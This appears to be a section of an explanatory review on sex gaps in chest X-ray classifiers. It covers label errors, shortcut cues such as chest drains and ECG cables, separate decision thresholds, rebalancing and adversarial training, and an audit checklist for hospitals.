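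The effect of altered labels on accuracy depended on how easily a network could tell the groups apart. A network trained to recognize sex reached an AUROC of 0.980 on CheXpert and 0.986 on MIMIC-CXR, but only 0.642 on one set of retina photographs. When the groups were hard to distinguish (an AUROC below 0.9), accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. When they were easy to distinguish, as in chest X-rays, accuracy fell mainly in the group with altered labels. In MIMIC-CXR, men's accuracy also fell significantly, perhaps because the model had learned a separate rule for each sex and so had fewer images to learn each one from.

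If women's X-rays are mislabeled in the training data, a network that recognizes sex can reproduce the errors in women alone. A network that cannot recognize sex will spread them across both sexes, and an audit of the sex gap would then miss the harm because it affects both about equally.

If a quarter of sick women are randomly labeled negative, a model calibrated to those labels gives a woman with a true risk p a score of 0.75p. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags men whose risk is at least 50% but women only if theirs is at least 67%. The order of the women's scores does not change, so their AUROC stays the same. A calibration check against the same faulty labels would not reveal the problem either. A threshold of 0.375 for women would correct this, but choosing it requires knowing that a quarter of sick women are mislabeled. If the reports had instead left out a particular kind of case in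 women, no threshold would help, because the model would never have learned to recognize it in them.

The validation images also matter because developers use them to set the threshold. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast density in mammograms, stresses that developers who need a threshold should check their validation data for label bias.

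### How often the labels are wrong

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) checked the "No Finding" label in MIMIC-CXR. A radiologist read 1,200 reports that the software had labeled "No Finding", about 200 from each sex in each of three ethnic groups, and agreed with the label in only 64.1% of them. The label's accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnic group, but it did differ by age, with the most errors in patients over 80 and the fewest in those aged 18 to 40.

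With about 600 reports per sex, chance can produce a difference of up to about 5 percentage points, so the check rules out only a large sex difference. The radiologist saw the reports but not the X-rays, so the check would not reveal disease that the original reader had overlooked in women. It also covered only reports labeled "No Finding", whereas sensitivity and the underdiagnosis rate are calculated from images labeled as diseased. The team did not measure errors in those labels.

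The age pattern may depend on the software, but it appeared again in a comparison of four labeling tools, including ChatGPT-4, described in EMJ's *Study Finds Age-Related Bias in NLP Tools for Chest X-ray Annotation*. Error rates were highest in patients over 80, averaging 15.8%. If the women in a test set are older than the men, their labels will contain more errors even if the software handles both sexes equally well.

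Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' scores with outcomes that do not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray, such as death in hospital and length of stay. If women died more often than men with the same "No Finding" score, the scores would be making women look healthier than they were, regardless of the labels. The differences the team describes were by age and ethnicity, not sex. Length of stay is a weak test, since it also depends on how the hospital treats each group.

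### Repeated images and the choice of test images

Weng and colleagues investigated why sex gaps persist after balancing the training data. Using the frontal images in ChestX-ray8 and CheXpert, they trained a separate ResNet-50 for each finding on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women. They repeated this over ten random splits and always tested on equal numbers of women and men.

They kept one image per patient because more than half of the patients with disease have over five images, compared with less than a quarter of those without. When a patient had several images, they chose one with the finding if there was one. Radiologists reporting on follow-up X-rays sometimes write only that nothing has changed since the last image, and software can record this as "No Finding" although the patient is still ill.

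Performance was consistently better with this rule than with a random image of each patient, especially in ChestX-ray8. The team took this as evidence of widespread label errors in that dataset. But the rule also makes the task easier. Anyone who ever had a positive label for the finding counts as a positive case, so the negative cases no longer include images taken between two episodes or shortly after treatment, which may be hard to classify. Having a radiologist read a sample of the excluded images would show how much of the improvement came from removing wrong labels.

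This set-up produced the pneumothorax results described earlier. Men had the higher AUROC in ChestX-ray8 and women in CheXpert, and large gaps appeared only when models were tested on ChestX-ray8 images, whichever dataset they were trained on. The cross-dataset test used a single training run with 50% women. The whole study measures AUROC, so it does not show how many sick women a hospital would miss at its classification threshold.

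*CLARiTy* (2025), which presents a vision transformer for chest X-rays, reports an average AUROC across findings of 0.825 in men and 0.824 in women on 25,595 images of the official ChestX-ray8 test set, and 0.809 and 0.806 at a lower image resolution. An average can hide gaps in opposite directions, and Weng and colleagues found that the better-performing sex varied by finding. Even so, these results do not support a general claim that models rank women's images less well in ChestX-ray8.

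### Breast tissue

Breast tissue absorbs X-rays and can leave the lung behind it underexposed. Ganz, Holm and Feragen suggested in 2021 that this might explain why classifiers do worse in women. Weng and colleagues tested the idea by cropping the lowest two fifths off every training and test image, which removed the breasts. Performance fell slightly in both sexes, and the gap remained.

The pneumothorax gap reverses between datasets, which is also evidence against breast tissue as the main cause, since women have breasts in both hospitals. Breast tissue could still have a smaller effect that is masked by larger differences between the datasets. Cropping also removes the bases of the lungs, so it cannot establish whether breast tissue affects the detection of findings that appear mainly there, such as a small pleural effusion.

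### Chest drains

Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The tube is visible on every X-ray taken while it is in place, so a network can learn to recognize the tube instead of the air. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, measured how much this improves a network's test results. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on CheXpert and tested them on 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without. They varied only how many of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, and none of the other images showed one. The table gives the AUROCs for the largest training set, 24,000 images.

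| Pneumothorax images with a drain | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on ChestX-ray8 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The networks did worst on patients without a drain. These are the patients triage software should find, since those with a drain have already been diagnosed and are under a doctor's care. An auditor of a triage tool should therefore calculate the sex gap for pneumothorax on images without drains, whatever the gap is on the whole test set.

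Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, connected chest drains to the sex gap. They grouped images that a network represents similarly and looked for groups with unusually large errors, measured by the average squared difference between score and label. They report that the group with the largest errors had fewer drains than average among patients without a pneumothorax and more than average among patients with one.

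The article's description of these groups does not match its chart of all annotated images. In the chart, errors were larger for patients with a pneumothorax but no drain and for patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, as would be expected if a classifier used drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. Scores were also higher with a drain than without one in both datasets and both sexes, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

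Drains were not equally common in women and men:

| Share of images with a chest drain | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray8, pneumothorax | 42.8% | 49.5% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 14.7% | 23.0% |

These differences could explain why the gap changes direction. In ChestX-ray8, men with a pneumothorax are more likely than women with one to have a drain, which makes their disease easier to detect. In CheXpert, the difference is among patients without a pneumothorax. The men are more likely to have a drain, which gives them misleadingly high scores and lowers the men's AUROC.

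Olesen and colleagues tested this on CheXpert. The AUROC differed significantly between the sexes on the natural mix of images (p < 0.001), but not after they equalized the share of drains in women and men (p > 0.1). They conclude that drains cause a large part of the gap. The p-values compare ten AUROCs per sex, one for each split of the data. If all ten models were tested on the same annotated images, the p-values mostly reflect variation between training runs and are weak evidence about new patients. The team also noticed that other diseases were distributed unevenly between the groups with large and small errors, but did not investigate this.

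ChestX-ray8 has no drain annotations for patients without a pneumothorax, so the team could not repeat the test there. A rough calculation suggests that the drains among pneumothorax patients explain little. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite an earlier study of ChestX-ray8 with an AUROC of 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. If these values hold for both sexes, the drain shares in the table give

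- women: 0.428 × 0.94 + 0.572 × 0.77 = 0.843
- men: 0.495 × 0.94 + 0.505 × 0.77 = 0.854.

The difference of 0.011 corresponds to a sex gap in sensitivity of about −0.02, assuming normally distributed scores and a false positive rate of 0.20. The pneumothorax gap in *CheXclusion* was +0.047, in the opposite direction. Drains in patients without a pneumothorax could add to the difference or cancel it, and determining which would require annotating the drains.

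Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found higher AUROCs for women overall in both datasets. For ChestX-ray8, this contradicts the result of Weng and colleagues, while Pedersen and colleagues found no notable difference. For CheXpert, the difference is in the same direction as Weng's, but drains do not explain it, because none of the negative test images had a drain. The finding is weak evidence in either direction, because the tests had only 150 positive and 150 negative images of each sex, and chance alone could produce an AUROC difference of up to about 0.07.

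### ECG cables and the limits of non-expert labels

Olesen and colleagues applied the same method to atelectasis and noticed that the groups with large and small errors differed in how many images showed heart monitor (ECG) cables. They labeled 100 images from each group.

| Images with ECG cables | Group with the smallest errors | Group with the largest errors |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
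| No atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The network thus did well when the cables agreed with the diagnosis and badly when they did not. This is good evidence that it uses the cables or something associated with them, such as being ill enough to need monitoring. It is much weaker evidence about the sex gap, because the team did not report how common the cables are in women and men or repeat the test with cables balanced between the sexes.

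The annotations are another weak point. Olesen and colleagues, who are not experts, labeled the ECG cables themselves. Two data science students with no medical imaging experience labeled the CheXpert drains for Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. They worked independently, discussed their disagreements, and discarded images they could not agree on. The discarded images are probably the ones with faint or partly hidden tubes, so drains are probably easier to see in the remaining sample than they usually are. Olesen and colleagues also point out that two sets of annotations for ChestX-ray8 differ significantly in how many pneumothorax images show a drain.

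Such errors can affect the balancing test. If annotators overlook more drains in women, for example because breast tissue covers part of the tube, a test set with equal recorded shares of drains in both sexes would still have a higher real share in women. An auditor can check this by having a radiologist relabel a random sample of X-rays from each sex.

### A checklist for an audit

The table lists the causes an auditor can check, how each one usually shows in the results, and a test for it.

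| What to look for | How it shows | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients recorded as healthy | More apparent false alarms in one sex, or no sign at all if the model has learned the same omission | A radiologist reads images with negative labels, by sex; compare scores with later outcomes |
| Healthy patients recorded as sick | Lower measured sensitivity in one sex, without a matching shift in false alarms | A radiologist reads images with positive labels, including some that the model detected |
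| Repeated images | The gap changes when a few patients leave the test set | Resample patients, or keep one image each and try several selection rules |
| Treatment devices | Higher scores with the device than without, in sick and healthy patients alike | Annotate the device and calculate the gap on images without it |
| Breast tissue | A gap in the same direction in every hospital | Crop the images and compare several datasets |
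| Peculiarities of one dataset | A gap on its images whichever dataset trained the model | Train and test across datasets |
| Age and other diseases | The gap shrinks within age bands | Match women and men on age and on accompanying diseases |

To find missing labels, an auditor needs to check both the images that the model flags despite a negative label and a random sample of those that are negative in both the model's output and the report. In the invented test set, model A flags 45 women and 30 men with negative labels. A radiologist who read those 75 images would find 15 sick women and no sick men. The same search with model B would find nobody, because the model misses the same women as the reports. Among the patients who are negative in both model B's output and the reports, 30 of the 300 women are sick and none of the 270 men, so a random sample of 100 images of each sex would contain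 about ten overlooked women.

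## Trying to reduce a gap and checking the result

A developer who finds a real sex gap can change the decision threshold, the training data or the network. Changing the threshold takes almost no effort, while retraining the whole network takes the most. The threshold is also the natural place to start because Lotfinia and colleagues found that sex differences within a hospital mostly come from it and not from how the model ranks X-rays. Published tests of these remedies offer limited help with a sex gap in sensitivity because many report results by race or age, measure AUROC, or show the figures for women and men only in charts.

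### Separate thresholds for women and men

In the shifted-scores example, women's scores are 0.3 too low, and a common threshold of 0.7 makes sensitivity 0.097 lower for women than for men. The table compares two ways of closing that gap with separate thresholds.

| | Both 0.7 | Women 0.4, men 0.7 | Women 0.55, men 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, women | 0.691 | 0.788 | 0.742 |
| Sensitivity, men | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.742 |
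| False positive rate, women | 0.159 | 0.242 | 0.198 |
| False positive rate, men | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.198 |

Lowering only the women's threshold raises their sensitivity and false-positive rate to the men's levels. If 10% of women have the disease, the hospital finds about 10 more sick women in every 1,000 and sends about 75 more healthy ones for unnecessary examinations. If only 2% have it, the hospital finds about 2 more sick women and sends 82 more healthy ones for unnecessary examinations.

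A hospital that cannot handle more false alarms could use the thresholds in the last column, which leave the total number of false alarms almost unchanged. The gap then closes partly because the model misses about 5 more of every 100 sick men. Researchers call it leveling down when a gap shrinks because results get worse for the better-served group.

Separate thresholds for women and men are appropriate when a model's scores are too low in women for no medical reason. If women's scores are lower because the disease is rarer in women, separate thresholds lead the hospital to flag women at a lower level of risk than men, so the calibration check described earlier should come first.

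One example from outside radiology is *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), which used survey answers to identify people who had had a heart attack. With the same threshold for both sexes, the model detected 75.4% of cases in women and 89.0% in men. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over repeated training runs. Setting separate thresholds for women and men closed it and also reduced the difference in false positive rates from 14.1 to 0.7 points, as one would expect if women's scores were simply lower overall. But the difference in positive predictive value widened from 3.8 to 7.0 points.

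### Which objections apply to a split by sex

In their 2021 audit, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned against separate thresholds. One objection is that a threshold is hard to estimate for a small group, such as patients of one sex, age band and race. The number of thresholds also multiplies with each attribute, so the audit's categories for MIMIC-CXR (two sexes, five age groups and six racial or ethnic groups) would require 60 per finding. Splitting by sex alone requires only two, and both groups are large.

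Setting a separate threshold for each sex is still unreliable for rare findings, because few validation images show them. The *CheXclusion* validation set for ChestX-ray8 has 6,855 images, which would include, for each sex, about 162 with pneumothorax, 85 with an enlarged heart and 7 with a hernia. If a developer used these images to set each sex's threshold at a sensitivity of 0.80, chance in the choice of images would leave an average absolute gap in sensitivity between the sexes among new patients. The gap would be about 0.035 for pneumothorax, 0.05 for an enlarged heart and 0.17 for hernia, and larger if some patients have several images. Separate thresholds would create gaps of this size even in a model that had none to begin with.

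Another objection is that a developer can give two groups the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate only where their ROC curves cross. Sensitivity alone can be equalized without a crossing, because each curve passes through every level of sensitivity. In the pneumonia model of Haupt and colleagues, for example, a lower threshold for women could raise their sensitivity from 0.80 to the men's 0.82. Assuming normally distributed scores, this would also raise women's false positive rate from 0.292 to about 0.32 and widen the gap in false positive rates from 0.07 to 0.10.

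Because the model ranks men's images better, no pair of thresholds equalizes both rates at a useful level. The developer would have to worsen the results for men by adding random answers. To match the women's rates exactly, the software could follow the model for 85% of men and label a random 69% of the other 15% positive, ignoring their X-rays. Among 250 men with pneumonia and 250 without, this would cause 5 more missed cases and 18 more false alarms, without helping any woman. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that such a step is ethically desirable.

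The team also notes that separate thresholds require the hospital to know each patient's group. This is easier for sex than for race, whose boundaries the team calls unclear, but the software still needs a rule for patients whose sex is not recorded or is recorded as neither male nor female.

### Separate thresholds for each X-ray view

A developer can set separate thresholds for front-to-back and back-to-front images, which avoids using the patient's sex. Lotfinia and colleagues report that *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reduced a difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups this way.

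Setting thresholds by view can reduce a sex gap only to the extent that the mix of views differs between women and men. Suppose a model detects 60% of cases on front-to-back images and 80% on the others, and front-to-back images are 10 percentage points more common among sick women than among sick men. The difference in views then makes sensitivity 2 percentage points lower in women. Most of the models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested had different false positive rates in women and men with the same view, so thresholds by view would probably leave most of those differences in place.

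### Balancing the training data

Zhang and colleagues compared nine training methods on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with separate models for "No Finding", pneumothorax and fracture. The simplest remedy balanced the groups by repeating images from the smaller ones until all were the same size. More complex ones gave extra weight during training to the group with the largest errors, or to images that an earlier model had misclassified. None of these beat balancing for the worst-off group on any measure. Balancing improved on ordinary training only in some cases, mostly in AUROC.

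Balancing the number of images in each group changes little for sex. A developer would have to repeat women's images about 1.5 times in CheXpert and 1.1 times in MIMIC-CXR, where the numbers are already almost equal. Balancing also leaves differences in prevalence unchanged. In MIMIC-CXR, 2.8% of women's images and 4.0% of men's have a positive label for pneumothorax, so men would still account for 59% of the cases in a dataset with equal numbers of images. By the earlier prevalence formula, a model with an AUROC of 0.90 in each sex that made full use of this difference would have a gap of about −0.06 when men's sensitivity is 0.80.

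A developer could also train the model on data in which pneumothorax is equally common in both sexes. The model would then stop giving women lower scores because of their sex, but it would overstate women's risk relative to men's at a hospital where the disease is rarer in women. Using one threshold for both sexes on these scores has much the same effect as using calibrated scores with a lower threshold for women.

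### Pooling data from several hospitals

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a smaller sex gap in their model trained on three datasets, but the labels and test patients also differed in that comparison. Lotfinia and colleagues also trained on pooled images, and most of their models still raised false alarms at different rates for women and men in MIMIC-CXR. A model trained on pooled data therefore still needs its threshold checked at each hospital.

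### Adjusting a network that is already trained

Retraining only the last layer takes much less computation than retraining the whole network. *From Detection to Mitigation* applies this method to four findings: an enlarged heart, lung opacity, edema and pleural effusion. The team took a DenseNet-121 that others had trained on CheXpert, extracted the 1,024 numbers it computes for each image, and compressed them. They then trained XGBoost on the compressed numbers. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The team had to fit about 20,000 parameters instead of 8 million.

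The team measured differences by sex, age and race in AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold. Before the change, the average difference was 1.6 points out of 100 for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race. The team reports that the new last layer reduced all three differences without lowering overall performance. The largest reductions came from also choosing the training images in rounds, adding those with the least certain predictions. This held both on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR, whose images the original network had not seen in training.

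The team shows the remaining sex differences only in charts, and the starting difference in AUPRC was 1.6 points, which left little to remove. Part of that difference may come from prevalence rather than the model, because AUPRC depends on prevalence and an enlarged heart is slightly rarer in women in this dataset (11.2% against 12.9%). AUPRC also does not show which sex a model misses more often at the hospital's threshold. The team chose the settings with a score that subtracts the three differences from overall performance, which favors models whose differences are small in the validation images partly by luck.

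The only miss rates that the team prints compare women of different races, for pleural effusion.

| Share of effusions missed | White women | Asian women | Black women | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.9% | 13.6% | 15.4% | 2.3 points |
| After | 14.9% | 13.9% | 14.3% | 1.0 point |

Most of the 1.3-point narrowing came from fewer misses in White women, but 0.3 points came from more misses in Asian women. The team had also chosen thresholds meant to keep sensitivity above 95%, but the reported miss rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 85%. Thresholds chosen on one set of images may not meet their sensitivity target on another, even when the gap between patient groups looks smaller.

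Another approach is to adjust the existing network, and *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (2022) tests two ways of doing this on MIMIC-CXR. One removes units from the network one at a time, starting with those that contribute most to the gap. The other briefly continues training to shrink a smooth approximation of the gap. Among the versions whose overall performance stays above a set minimum, both methods keep the one with the smallest gap. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, both reduced an already mild sex gap in sensitivity without lowering balanced accuracy. So did randomly changing some of the model's answers to equalize the error rates.

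That test was easier than clinical practice, because the images without the finding all came from patients with no finding of any kind. The methods also did worse on a larger gap, for pneumonia in White and Hispanic patients, which only the random changes reduced satisfactorily. But random changes can also lower accuracy. In the same study's models that predicted death in hospital from patient records instead of X-rays, they cut the sensitivity gap between age groups from 0.11 to 0.01 but lowered balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.57. Continued training also cut the gap to 0.01, with a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

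### Adversarial training and leveling down

Adversarial training is meant to remove information about sex from the classifier's internal features. A second network learns to predict the patient's sex from those features, and the developer trains the classifier both to detect disease and to make that prediction fail. A setting controls how much weight the second goal has.

Zhang and colleagues varied this weight for "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR, comparing ethnic groups, and did the same with two methods that directly penalize differences in score distributions between groups. With a large enough weight, all three methods equalized sensitivity and false positive rates. But AUROC fell sharply, calibration worsened, and no group improved on any measure at any weight. Even the worst-off group did worse, which makes this a severe form of leveling down.

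Zhang and colleagues also explain why such models are hard to use in a clinic. If the scores of some groups are distorted, the hospital flags those groups at a different actual risk, even though the threshold looks the same for everyone. Adversarial training can therefore have the same effect as a hidden threshold for each group. An explicit threshold for women has the advantage that doctors can see and discuss it.

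The team recommends judging a remedy by the results of the worst-off group instead of the size of the gap. A developer can always make a model that is good for everyone equal by worsening its results for some, but it is much harder to make an equal model good for everyone. They add that some gaps need no correction, for example when a disease is harder to see in older patients because they have other illnesses.

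Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, reached a more favorable result. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. Within that hospital, adversarial training and giving extra weight to the worst-off group closed gaps with little loss of AUROC. Their main example is a 20-point gap between age groups in the rate of missed cases of an enlarged heart.

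For sex, they found that models whose features made the patient's sex easier to predict had larger sex gaps in missed pneumothorax (r = 0.59). Among "No Finding" models, those with a smaller sex gap in underdiagnosis tended to have a larger difference in calibration error between women and men (r = −0.73), meaning that the reliability of their scores differed more by sex.

The two studies may disagree partly because of how they chose their models. The 2024 team trained 216 models for each combination of label and patient grouping and looked for the smallest gap at a given AUROC. Among so many models, some will have a small gap by chance, and only testing them on new patients can show whether the gap stays small.

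Other attempts to remove sex information have had small effects. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* edits the X-ray to hide signs of sex and age. The AUROC gap between the sexes fell from 0.031 to 0.026, a change too small to distinguish from chance without a very large test set. In the heart attack study, deleting the sex variable left a sensitivity gap of 0.043 and lowered specificity more than the other remedies did, because age, general health and smoking carried some of the same information.

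### Whether a fair model stays fair at another hospital

Yang and colleagues also tested their models on images from other hospitals, including ChestX-ray8, CheXpert and PadChest. Models with a higher AUROC at the original hospital also had a higher AUROC elsewhere. The size of a model's gaps at the original hospital predicted their size elsewhere much less reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of label and patient grouping, models with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in 3 more the correlation between the two was positive but weak.

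Their example for sex is a "No Finding" model trained on CheXpert. There, the underdiagnosis rate differed by only 0.1 percentage points between women and men. On MIMIC-CXR, it was 3.2 points higher in women. The team splits the new gap into three parts:

new gap = old gap + change in women − change in men.

The model became worse for both sexes, with the rate rising by 3.9 points in women and 0.8 in men. That gives a gap of −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0 points, close to the reported figure given that the published numbers are rounded. An audit at Stanford alone would not have found this gap.

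Separate thresholds can fail in the same way. Suppose a second hospital, where women's scores are not shifted, adopts the thresholds from the shifted-scores example, 0.4 for women and 0.7 for men. Sensitivity there would be 0.864 in women and 0.788 in men, and the false positive rate would be 0.345 in women and 0.242 in men. The separate thresholds would create a sensitivity gap of +0.076 where none existed and send 10 more of every 100 healthy women for unnecessary examinations.

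Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose a model for a new hospital. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and patient grouping, choosing the model whose features contained the least information about patients' sex, age or race led to smaller gaps on the outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. The published p-value for this comparison, about 10⁻⁹³, is far smaller than a rank test on 42 values per method could produce, so the test probably treated bootstrap samples as independent observations. The combinations also mix sex with age and race, so the result does not show how well the method works for sex alone.

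In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, a lead researcher on the study, advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough. A hospital that buys a finished product usually cannot do this, but it can test the product on its own patients. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require testing on outside data and relied on the manufacturer's assessment.

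### What to measure again after a change

After any change, the auditor should recalculate sensitivity and the false positive rate for women and men, for each finding at each hospital. The gap in sensitivity can shrink because the model has improved for women or because it has become worse for men. If women's sensitivity and false positive rate both rise, the change has probably had the same effect as lowering the threshold. If women's sensitivity rises at the same false positive rate, the model ranks their images better. If men's sensitivity falls toward the women's, the gap has narrowed because the model misses more findings in men.

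The test patients must be different from those used to set the thresholds or choose the remedy. The old and new versions of the classifier should run on the same images, because the uncertainty in the improvement then comes only from images whose classification changed. Suppose the old version detects 138 of 200 sick women and the new one detects the same 138 and 20 more. The improvement of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.021. Testing each version on a different group of 200 sick women would give a standard error of 0.044 for the same improvement.

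Each hospital needs its own results, since pooled figures can hide gaps that run in opposite directions at different hospitals. A small hospital may have too few cases for a useful test. With 50 positive images of each sex and a true sensitivity of 0.80 for both, chance alone produces a gap larger than 0.16 about one time in 20. A small hospital can combine its counts over several months or years, as long as the software and the thresholds stay the same.
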